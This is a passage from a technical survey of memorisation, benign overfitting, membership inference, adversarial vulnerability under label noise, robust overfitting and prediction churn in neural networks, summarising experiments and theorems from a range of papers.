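Removing the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The long-tail theory predicts this pattern, since each memorised image mainly helps the network classify other images of the same rare kind.

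Some of the benefit is an artefact of dataset collection. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, particularly in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs, though, had an influence below 0.4, and most of these looked very similar but came from different sets of photographs.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. Only 38 examples had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features came from a network that had already seen every example, so most of the memorisation must have been in those features.

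### Suppressing memorisation

If memorising rare examples is useful, preventing it should reduce accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues tested this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), using an extra output layer, or *head*. They gave every training image a second, random label that stayed the same throughout training. The head learned to predict this label from the network's internal features, while the rest of the network trained on the real labels as usual. Because the second labels are random, the head can succeed only if the features identify individual images.

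On ImageNet, the head eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, with 100,000 possible labels. It failed when Becker and colleagues attached it to an untrained network, so the identifying features must have developed during training.

Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that changed the features to make the head fail. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, which suggests that it came from suppressing image-specific features. On CIFAR-100, the penalty left training accuracy unchanged but reduced test accuracy. This happened with two architectures, so the difference from ImageNet is probably due to the dataset.

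Their explanation is that memorisation helps when there are too few examples of each kind. The other experiments mostly agree:

- On smaller subsets of ImageNet, the networks memorised more, but suppressing memorisation no longer improved accuracy.
- On a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, networks with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.
- With wrong labels added to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.
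- On a version of CIFAR-100 without near-duplicates between the training and test sets, the penalty did less harm, so duplicates explain part of the original loss.

The ImageNet gain is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears. Penalising image-specific features in the last of the network's 12 layers increased them in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all 12 layers, it suppressed these features throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve. The original gain may have come from moving memorisation to earlier layers, or the broader penalty may have also removed useful features.

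The head also measures something different from Feldman's score. The correlation between the two across CIFAR-100 training images was only 0.08. Two nearly identical images with the same unusual label may both have low Feldman scores, because the network can learn the label from either one, but the head may still distinguish them. A network can also need an example to learn its label, yet keep few of the example's other details. Becker and colleagues' results therefore don't directly test Feldman's theory, although the harm to rare classes fits it well.

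### Combining rare examples

A memorised example can also help with inputs that resemble it only in part. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for smallest-norm linear regression when each input has only a few active features. The many examples without rare features determine the weights of the common ones. If a rare feature appears in a single example, the part of the label that the common features don't explain is the rare feature's contribution plus noise. Fitting that label exactly gives the rare feature about the right weight. The model can then predict well on inputs that combine several rare features it has never seen together. The squared error from noise grows in proportion to the number of rare features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

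Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images in the dataset were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared once in training, with an assigned value from 0 to 9. Each test input contained two of these characters. A network that processed the images separately and added its three outputs had a test loss of 0.18. A strong penalty on large weights raised its test loss to 2.87, although its training loss was still only 0.02. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. Memorisation therefore helped only when the architecture could combine what the network had memorised.

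The test inputs seem to have reused the same character images as the training set. The experiment therefore shows that networks can recombine memorised values, but not that they can recognise a new drawing of a character seen once. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled, because the mistake affects every combination that includes it.

### Membership inference

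Memorisation can expose private information even when it improves accuracy. In a *membership inference* attack, someone with access to a model tries to guess whether an example was in its training set. If the model was trained on hospital records, a correct guess may reveal that someone was a patient.

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly. It is right about members with probability 1 minus the training error, and about non-members with probability equal to the test error. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

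½ + (train-test gap)/2.

Becker and colleagues' ImageNet network had a training accuracy of about 93% and a test accuracy of 67%, so this attack would be right about 63% of the time. They trained a second network to attack the first using all of its output scores, and the second network was right only 64.3% of the time. Their penalty reduced that to 62.3%.

These averages can hide severe exposure of a few people. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 records have a memorisation score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. The expected gap is 0.1 percentage points, and the simple attack is barely better than chance overall. But for each of those 50 records, the model is right exactly when the record was in the training set, so its answer reveals membership with certainty. Adding 50,000 easy records would halve the gap without protecting any of the 50.

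*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for measuring how many training-set members an attack identifies when it mislabels very few non-members as members, such as 0.1%. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) shows that even this measure can mislead if it is calculated over the whole dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, an attack identified only 4% of members overall. At the same rate, it identified the most vulnerable image's membership 99.9% of the time, when tested across many training runs with and without that image.

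*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) points out that how worrying such figures are depends on how likely membership was to begin with. If only one candidate in 1,000 was in the training set, an attack that correctly flags 4% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members will be wrong about 96% of the candidates it flags. Even at the rates for the most vulnerable image, it would be wrong about half of them. This makes large-scale searches for members unreliable, but an attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's data was in the training set can still learn a lot.

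### Language models

Language models are harder to test because they output text instead of a single label, and many of them see most of their training text only about once. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapts Feldman's score by comparing how accurately models trained with and without a passage predict its words. Since retraining large models takes so much compute, researchers often count the passages that a model can reproduce word for word instead. By this measure, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, according to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). *Position* (2026) warns that when a model seems to have memorised a text after seeing it once, it has often just reconstructed it from a template or common phrases. It also cites evidence that membership inference on Pythia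 models is barely more accurate than guessing, partly because they train on huge datasets for about one epoch. Memorised text can also become extractable later in training. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), a model revealed 177 email addresses it had seen earlier only after further training on other text. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the addresses and repeated that training, the model no longer reproduced 167 of them.

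## Instability around training points

Test error does not measure how close the test inputs are to other inputs that the classifier would get wrong. A network may correctly classify a photograph of a dog, then classify it as an ostrich after a change to the pixels too small for people to see. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

Fix an allowed distance ρ, such as the most that any one pixel may change. A classifier f is *unstable* at an input x if some input z within ρ of x gets a different class from x. Its *adversarial error* is

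P( f(z) ≠ f\*(x) for some z within ρ of x ),

where f\*(x) is the true class of x. Since z may be x itself, adversarial error is never below clean error, the error against the true labels. It equals clean error plus the share of inputs that f classifies correctly but at which it is unstable.

Clean error and adversarial error can differ greatly. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all have the same true class, but 1,000 randomly placed training examples have the wrong label. A classifier that is wrong only within 0.0000001 of each mislabelled example fits every label and has a clean error of at most 0.02%. But if inputs may move by up to 0.001, its adversarial error is about 86%, because that share of inputs can reach a point where the classifier is wrong. A classifier that ignored the wrong labels would have almost the same clean error and no adversarial error.

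### Tiny regions close to every input

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* proves that something similar happens to every interpolating classifier, provided the data fill a bounded region and any input in it can receive a wrong label. Finitely many balls of radius ε can cover the region. With enough data, every ball probably contains a mislabelled training example, and an interpolating classifier repeats the wrong label there. Every input is then within 2ε of an error. Since ε can be as small as we like, the classifier's errors become *dense* as the data grow, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every input.

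If overfitting is also benign, the total probability of these regions shrinks to zero. Belkin compares them to raisins in a loaf of bread, found everywhere but taking up almost no room. A random change to an input will usually miss these regions, but a deliberate search can find one. Real networks likewise tolerate random pixel noise much better than targeted changes. Belkin adds that other mechanisms probably contribute to adversarial examples.

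The density argument doesn't specify how much data is enough. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a version that does. Take any closed, bounded region C that contains a share μ(C) of the data. Let N be its *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it, and suppose that noise flips each two-class training label with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

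m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) × ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4.

For inputs between 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.001, N is 1,000. With 10% label noise and δ = 5%, about 850,000 examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 25%, whatever the classifier and however it was trained. The idea of the proof is as follows:

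1. One of the two true classes makes up at least half of the data in C. Assign each input of that class to one of the N balls that contain it.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than half of the average share. The discarded balls together hold at most half of the class, so the rest hold at least μ(C)/4 of all data.
3. Each training example has a probability of at least μ(C)η/(4N) of landing in a given remaining ball, belonging to the chosen class and receiving a wrong label. With m examples, all the remaining balls will probably contain at least one such example.
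4. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are within ρ of each other. An adversary can therefore move any input of that class in the ball to the mislabelled example, where the classifier is wrong.

An earlier theorem in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) required the data to lie in dense balls that each contained a single class. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem requires neither condition.

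### Why the guarantee is out of reach for images

Covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for ρ = 0.2 the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images if C contains every possible image. (An exact count of the balls gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is also unattainable.) Yet networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images become more vulnerable when some of the labels are wrong.

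No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give a counterexample with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They prove that some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ examples, with any rate of label noise below 100%, and still have an adversarial error that tends to zero as d grows. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly all far apart, so a classifier can be wrong only at the mislabelled points, and hardly any new input will be near one. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

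Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem is more useful when some of the data are clustered. If 20% of inputs lie in a region small enough for one ball to cover, a number of examples proportional to 1/η is enough to guarantee an adversarial error of 5%. This guarantee is weaker, but it doesn't require an astronomically large dataset.

### Label noise in trained networks

To test the effect in a simple case, Sanyal and colleagues took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to them. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network. The result depended on the variance of the pixel noise:

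- At 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels. Test error and adversarial error both stayed low.
- At 0.3, the network began to fit wrong labels as their share grew. Adversarial error rose rapidly while test error stayed very low.
- At 0.5, the network fitted every label. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose more.

The middle case is the clearest, because fitting noise did serious damage but barely affected test error. Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the network's internal features in two dimensions, and most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. The network had far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when it had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

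The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST dataset and, with three architectures, on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones and attacked the trained networks with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the loss without exceeding the allowed change. Adversarial error rose steeply with label noise, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. (An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so its success rate only gives a lower limit on adversarial error.)

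Paleka and Sanyal took rough figures from the CIFAR-10 curves for one of these architectures, DenseNet121. With 10% label noise, adversarial error was about 80% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.004. With 70% label noise, it was about 80% when each value could change by only up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

They used these figures to check whether the theorem could explain the results if images vary in only k dimensions. The number of examples the theorem requires is then roughly proportional to 1/(ηρᵏ). For the two combinations to require the same number, 4ᵏ would have to equal 7, so k would be about 1.4. Photographs realistically vary in more dimensions than that, so something other than the density of mislabelled points must make networks vulnerable.

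Paleka and Sanyal suspect that adversarial vulnerability depends on the shape of the regions a classifier labels wrongly. If the data lie along a line in a plane, a classifier can fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line only at that point and whose wide bar sits just above the line. The bar causes no test errors because every test input is on the line. But an adversary can get any input beneath the bar misclassified by moving it up slightly. A few wrong labels can therefore make a large part of the data vulnerable without increasing test error. The example is artificial, but Paleka and Sanyal report similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks.

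The kind of label noise also affects how vulnerable a network is. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, who got about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. On both datasets, these networks were less vulnerable than networks trained with the same share of uniformly random errors. On CIFAR-10, they were hardly more vulnerable than networks trained on the original labels.

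Experiments that flip labels at random probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes. A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours for the error to affect. The images that people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that they were atypical. Uniform random flips also affect ordinary pictures, which have many neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal prove that such flips are nearly as damaging as the worst deliberate choice of wrong labels, if the adversary may move inputs twice as far and the dataset is larger by a logarithmic factor.

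### Evidence that fitted noise is not the only cause

The amount of noise a network fits does not seem to determine how vulnerable it is to attack. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained many architectures on CIFAR-10 after giving half of the images random labels. They found no correlation between how many wrong labels a network had fitted and how often an attack called SimBA succeeded against it. Some networks resisted the attack but generalised badly from the noisy labels, while others generalised well but were easy to attack.

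This result is compatible with the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, who varied the noise while keeping the architecture the same. Forouzesh and colleagues varied the architecture and training settings at a fixed noise level, and these may affect vulnerability more than the noise does. About 22,500 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, so even a network that fitted a tenth of them would have had over 2,000 errors for an attack to exploit. The result is still a good reason not to use adversarial error to compare how much noise different networks have fitted.

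Networks trained on nearly clean labels are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues found a few mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, but they conclude that removing them would not make networks robust. They think the features a network learns are another cause. They trained a network on the 100 fine-grained classes of CIFAR-100, then merged its outputs into broader classes. It had a lower adversarial error than a network trained directly on the broader classes, at every perturbation size they tested.

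### Spikes and plateaus

The simplest picture of harmless interpolation has a narrow spike at each mislabelled example. The classifier gives the wrong label there and returns to the right one almost immediately. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* tested this picture by measuring how sharply the loss changes around training images, in three steps:

1. Make a series of increasingly altered copies of a training image by removing some of its finest details. Joining the copies gives a path that leads away from the image but stays among plausible pictures.
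2. At points along the path, measure the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, while keeping the training label fixed. A large gradient means that a small change in the picture changes the loss a lot.
3. Average this size along each path, over several paths per image and over all training images.

If x(t) is the position after a distance t along a path of length ℓ, the sharpness of that path is

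(1/ℓ) ∫ ‖∂loss/∂x‖ dt.

The experiments used networks of increasing width, trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Sharpness peaked near the interpolation threshold, where test error also peaks in double descent, and was highest around the mislabelled images. It fell again in wider networks. The widest networks confidently gave the wrong label to mislabelled images, such as a cat labelled "dog", and to their altered copies, so the predictions changed little around those images.

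Fitting the training data more smoothly doesn't always improve test accuracy. When every CIFAR-10 label was random, larger networks still fitted the data more smoothly, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. In another experiment, 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 received mostly wrong labels. As the networks grew, test error still showed double descent on the other 80 classes, but not on the corrupted ones. The paper suggests that large networks gain more from fitting the correctly labelled majority smoothly than they lose around the wrong labels.

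These results refute the idea that large networks confine each wrong label to a single point, but the plateaus may still be small, because an image with some fine detail removed is much closer to the original than a different photograph of a cat is. The gradient is also an imperfect measure of smoothness, because the usual classification loss becomes almost flat wherever the network is very confident in the training label, even if its scores are changing quickly. Accuracy on altered copies doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

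Plateaus also don't rule out adversarial examples, because the measure averages over ordinary alterations, while an adversary looks for the worst one. The earlier linear classifier shows how different the average and worst cases can be. It had one useful feature of +1 or −1 and used 10,000 tiny irrelevant features to fit 100 noisy labels. Because it is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so it can't have spikes.

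The useful feature contributes about ±0.7 to the model's score. The irrelevant weights have a combined norm of about 7 because they fit 100 residuals, each with a variance of 0.51. Moving an input a distance of about 0.1 against these weights can therefore change its predicted class, even though each irrelevant feature changes by only about a tenth of its standard deviation. Without the fitted noise, the input would have to move a distance of 1 along the useful feature to change class.

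A random move of length 0.1 changes the score by about 0.007, because it almost never points along the weight vector. The classifier therefore resists random changes, and its test error is almost optimal, so its overfitting is benign by that measure. But an adversary can flip nearly every prediction, which makes the overfitting catastrophic by adversarial error.

### Why a smooth fit needs many weights

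Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noise smoothly takes far more weights than just fitting it. They measured smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the steepest slope of the function anywhere. Suppose there are n training examples with noisy labels, the inputs have d dimensions and a typical length of about 1, and the model has p weights of reasonable size. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any model that fits the labels clearly better than the noise level allows must satisfy

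L ≥ √(nd/p).

The argument compares how unlikely a smooth function is to fit noise with how many functions the model can represent:

1. In high dimensions, a function with slope at most L is nearly constant over most of the inputs, typically within about L/√d of its average. This follows from *isoperimetry*, a property of distributions such as the uniform distribution on a sphere.
2. Such a function can match the random part of n labels only by a very unlikely coincidence, with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²).
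3. A model with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably from one another.
4. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound.

About n weights can be enough to fit n labels, but also keeping the network's slope near 1 takes about nd weights, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, whereas the small Inception network that fitted random labels had 1.65 million weights. Real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, so the true requirement may be much lower.

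The linear classifier fits this law closely. A linear model has about as many weights as input dimensions, so √(nd/p) is about √n, which is 10 for 100 examples. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the noise, about 0.7, gives the slope of 7 calculated above. Adding more irrelevant features would not reduce the slope, because d and p would grow together. Fitting the same noise more smoothly would take more weights per input dimension, which a linear model cannot have.

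*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* presents its measurements as support for the law, because sharpness fell as networks grew past the interpolation threshold. The support is indirect, since the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere and the experiments measured an average near the training images. The law also sets only a lower limit on the slope, so although small models cannot fit noise smoothly, training may still give a large model a steep slope.

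### Robust overfitting

*Adversarial training* is meant to reduce adversarial error directly. At each step, an attack alters the training images to increase the loss, and the network trains on the altered images with their original labels. To fit a wrong label, the network has to output that label throughout a neighbourhood of the image, which is harder than doing so at a single point.

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial error on test images fell until shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, then rose for most of the remaining epochs. Adversarial error on training images kept falling, and ordinary test error didn't show the same rise. They call this *robust overfitting* and found it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet.

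The harm was large enough that stopping at the best epoch matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods proposed since the original form of adversarial training. Rice and colleagues also observed double descent as they made the networks wider, but double descent did not explain why adversarial error rose during training. A team that watches only ordinary test error would miss the problem and might keep a network from a much later epoch than the most robust one.

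(A similar name refers to something else. In adversarial training with a weak one-step attack, a network can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers call this "catastrophic overfitting", but it has nothing to do with the limiting error that defines catastrophic overfitting in the benign–tempered–catastrophic taxonomy.)

Adversarially trained networks still fit label noise, which may contribute to robust overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, of which 994 were mislabelled. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly 88% of them. The examples it failed to fit were almost all mislabelled, but this is a weaker finding than their claim that robust training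 ignores label noise.

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images. These images had higher memorisation scores than average, and the networks often misclassified test images that closely resembled them. Adversarial training may therefore reduce accuracy partly because it stops networks from memorising rare examples that an ordinary network would have memorised.

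Sanyal and colleagues report this drawback for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different strengths. The errors below are for unaltered images, and the allowed change is the maximum Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one.

| Allowed change during training | Training error | Test error | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 4.75% | 4.73 points |
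| 0.25 | 2.77% | 7.23% | 4.46 points |
| 1.0 | 13.97% | 18.38% | 4.41 points |

Stronger adversarial training nearly quadrupled test error but barely changed the train-test gap, because training error rose by a similar amount. Both errors were measured on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training is meant to reduce error on attacked images. Detecting robust overfitting requires attacking held-out images at different epochs during training and comparing the resulting errors.

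## Single predictions that change while accuracy holds

A network's answer can also change when the input stays exactly the same, because someone has trained the network again. Accuracy may hardly move. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem are each right on 80% of cases. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong. If a share b of all cases fools both, they disagree on

(20% − b) + (20% − b) = 40% − 2b.

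When two classifiers each have a test error of 20%, how often they disagree depends on b, the share of test cases that both get wrong. If they make the same mistakes, b is 20% and they never disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, b is 4% and they disagree on 32% of cases. If they share no mistakes, b is 0 and they disagree on 40%. Test error is the same in all three situations, and so is the train-test gap if the classifiers' training errors are equal.

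*Churn* is the share of test examples whose predicted class differs between two training runs of the same model. It matters most when people use individual predictions to make decisions, such as which patient gets a treatment or which molecule a laboratory makes next.

### A different random seed

The *random seed* determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random changes to the training images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two leading methods have differed by less than one point, so researchers could mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

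Almost all of this spread is luck. Jordan split the test set into halves and picked the best quarter of runs on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. The runs behaved as if each test image were a separate biased coin. If a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, and mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of test error over n images is

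(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Only the small excess can come from real differences in quality. Jordan estimates from this excess that accuracy on the whole population has a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs.

The seed affects single predictions far more than overall accuracy. One test image came out right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. For either image, two runs will disagree nearly half of the time, with one right and the other wrong. With 10,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.145 points, the variance formula implies that εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages about 0.021. Two runs differ in whether they are right about image i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so they differ on about 4.2% of the test set, or 420 images. That is a lot for networks that each get only about 560 images wrong and typically differ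 by about 0.05 points in population accuracy.

There is little point in searching for a good seed, but the seed still determines the network's answer for hundreds of images. Fixing the seed makes those answers reproducible but no less arbitrary. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights changes as many predictions as using a new seed. Jordan confirmed this, although the result depended on how long training lasted.

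Population accuracy varies between seeds in some settings. After only 4 epochs of training, its standard deviation was 0.52 points. When Jordan adapted the language model BERT to a small paraphrase-detection task, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose training was unstable. Training the larger version several times and keeping the best run therefore finds a better network. The standard deviation also grew when the test inputs came from a different source from the training data. For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

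### A different training sample

Retraining in practice often means training on new data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the effect on nine chemistry benchmarks with two classes each. For each benchmark they drew ten *bootstrap samples*, which are random draws with replacement, each as large as the original training set. They trained a small network on each sample and compared all 45 pairs of networks. Five of the benchmarks show the pattern:

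| Benchmark | Training examples | Accuracy | Average accuracy difference | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB-Martins (crossing the blood–brain barrier) | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| CYP2D6-Sub (breakdown by a liver enzyme) | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 13.3% |
| AMES (causing mutations) | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |
| BACE (blocking an enzyme) | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
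| MOF-thermal (heat stability of porous materials) | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |

Across all nine benchmarks, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points between two training runs, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the predicted labels flipped. On BACE, churn fell only from 18.2% with 200 training examples to 16.1% with all 968, and the decline wasn't steady. On the three most unbalanced benchmarks, predictions for examples of the rarer class flipped two to four times as often as those for examples of the more common class.

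The figures are a rough guide to how much predictions would change if the networks were trained on fresh samples instead of bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original examples, which probably makes the networks less stable than training on the full set would. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original examples, which makes the networks more alike than fresh samples would.

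*Bagging* trains several networks on different bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. With five networks, it cut churn by 40% to 54% on every benchmark without reducing accuracy. A *deep ensemble* also averages five networks, but trains them on the same sample with different seeds. It changed churn by less than one point on eight of the nine benchmarks and cut it by 4.6 points on MOF-thermal. Averaging over random dropout patterns, or over the weights from different epochs, didn't help consistently either. A likely reason is that averaging over seeds removes only the variation that seeds cause, and these small networks seem to vary mainly because of their training data.

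Prastalo and Jablonka also propose *twin-bootstrap*, which trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples and penalises disagreement between their predictions. Compared with a single network, it cut churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The penalty strength that suited the small networks lowered a large pretrained image network's accuracy by 26 points, but a penalty 30 times weaker avoided that drop.

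Low churn doesn't mean predictions are right, as Prastalo and Jablonka acknowledge. A classifier that gives every molecule the same label has no churn. Churn is more useful for finding fragile predictions. With one extra retraining, a chemist who reviewed the 30% of predictions that looked least stable would cover 48% to 83% of all flips, depending on the benchmark.

Counting flips can also miss large changes in a predicted probability. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and compared logistic regression, a simple model with a single best fit to any given dataset, with a two-layer network of about 34,000 weights. They trained each model 100 times and measured, for each patient, the width of the range that held the middle 95% of the predicted risks. Both models were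 right about 73% of the time when trained on 500 patients and 74% when trained on 5,000.

For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, retraining on new samples of 500 patients made an individual's predicted risk vary over a range of 26 points with logistic regression and 49 points with the network. The same patient could therefore get a predicted risk of 20% from one training of the network and nearly 70% from another. With 5,000 patients per sample, the ranges narrowed to 8 and 15 points. When only the seed changed, logistic regression's predictions didn't vary, while the network's range was 14 points with 500 patients and 9 points with 5,000.

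Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of drawing a new sample, but their figures only partly support this. In their simulation, changing the seed produced a range 28% as wide as changing the sample did with 500 patients, and 60% as wide with 5,000, so the seed's relative importance grew with the dataset.

A wide range of predictions changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold for acting, which was a risk of about 53% in the simulation. For patients just below the threshold, with a true risk of 40% to 50%, two networks trained on different samples of 500 led to different decisions 40% of the time, compared with 30% for logistic regression. For patients with a true risk of 10% to 20%, the network's predictions ranged over 32 points, but the decisions differed only 0.2% of the time. Miller and Blume also used real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments.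 The threshold there was about 7%, and predictions varied most for high-risk patients, so much of the variation did not affect decisions.

### Sensitivity to a single example

Learning theory has an older notion of instability, which concerns the effect of replacing one training example instead of the whole sample. *Algorithmic stability* requires this effect to be small. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026), a method has stability β if replacing any one of the n training examples, with the same randomness in both trainings, changes the expected loss on any possible example by at most β. The expected train-test gap is then also at most β, which follows from comparing the losses of networks trained with each example and with a fresh example in its place. A similar comparison, between networks trained with and without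 each example, explains why the average memorisation score equals the expected gap.

A classifier can predict well without having a small β. If it fits noisy labels exactly, its gap is at least as large as the Bayes error, so by this argument its β cannot be small. The smallest-norm linear classifier that fits 100 noisy labels with the help of 10,000 tiny irrelevant features is again an example. If we flip one training label from +1 to −1 and retrain, the score at that training input must move from +1 to −1, so the predicted class there flips. At a new input, the score typically moves by about 0.03. Scores at new inputs are around 0.7 in size, so the predicted class almost never changes there, and the average error hardly changes either.

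Katende uses the same kind of regression model to argue that some interpolating methods have nearly optimal error even though they cannot satisfy a small stability bound of the type in the paper. Replacing one training example moves the fit in directions that strongly affect a few predictions but contribute almost nothing to the population error, so overfitting can be benign even when the model is unstable to such a replacement.

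Churn can also be high even when replacing one training example has a small average effect. For a nearest-neighbour rule with 50,000 training examples, replacing one changes the nearest neighbour of only about 2 in every 50,000 inputs. But redrawing the whole training set replaces all 50,000, and if noise flips 20% of the labels, that changes 32% of the predictions.

Nikolaou gives a condition that does rule this out. Suppose replacing one of n training examples changes the prediction at an input with probability s. With two classes, at most a fraction ns of retrained models can then predict something other than the most common answer at that input. For the nearest-neighbour rule, ns is about 0.64, which guarantees nothing because the fraction can never exceed one half. The bound is useful only when s is well below 1/n.

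### Forgetting during training

Predictions also change between epochs of a single training run. Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2024), in *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, define the *forget fraction* F at epoch e as the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly at that epoch and wrongly at the end of training. If L is the share that it gets wrong at epoch e and right at the end, then

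final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly halfway through training. By the end, it also classifies 90 of the other 200 correctly but gets 40 of the original 800 wrong, for a total of 850. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, and a plot of test error would show only improvement. The forget fraction, the share of test images that the network once classified correctly but now gets wrong, is 4%. Stern and colleagues call such a loss of accuracy on part of the data *local overfitting*, and larger gains elsewhere can hide it.

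Several kinds of image network were trained on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, without added label noise. All of them forgot some test images, even when overall accuracy never fell. On ImageNet, three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were about equally accurate, but the forget fraction rose with size. The forget fraction was also much larger for a ResNet-18 trained on only 10% of CIFAR-100 than for one trained on more data. In runs with label noise and epoch-wise double descent, the test images that the networks forgot while accuracy fell were mostly different from those they got right when accuracy rose again.

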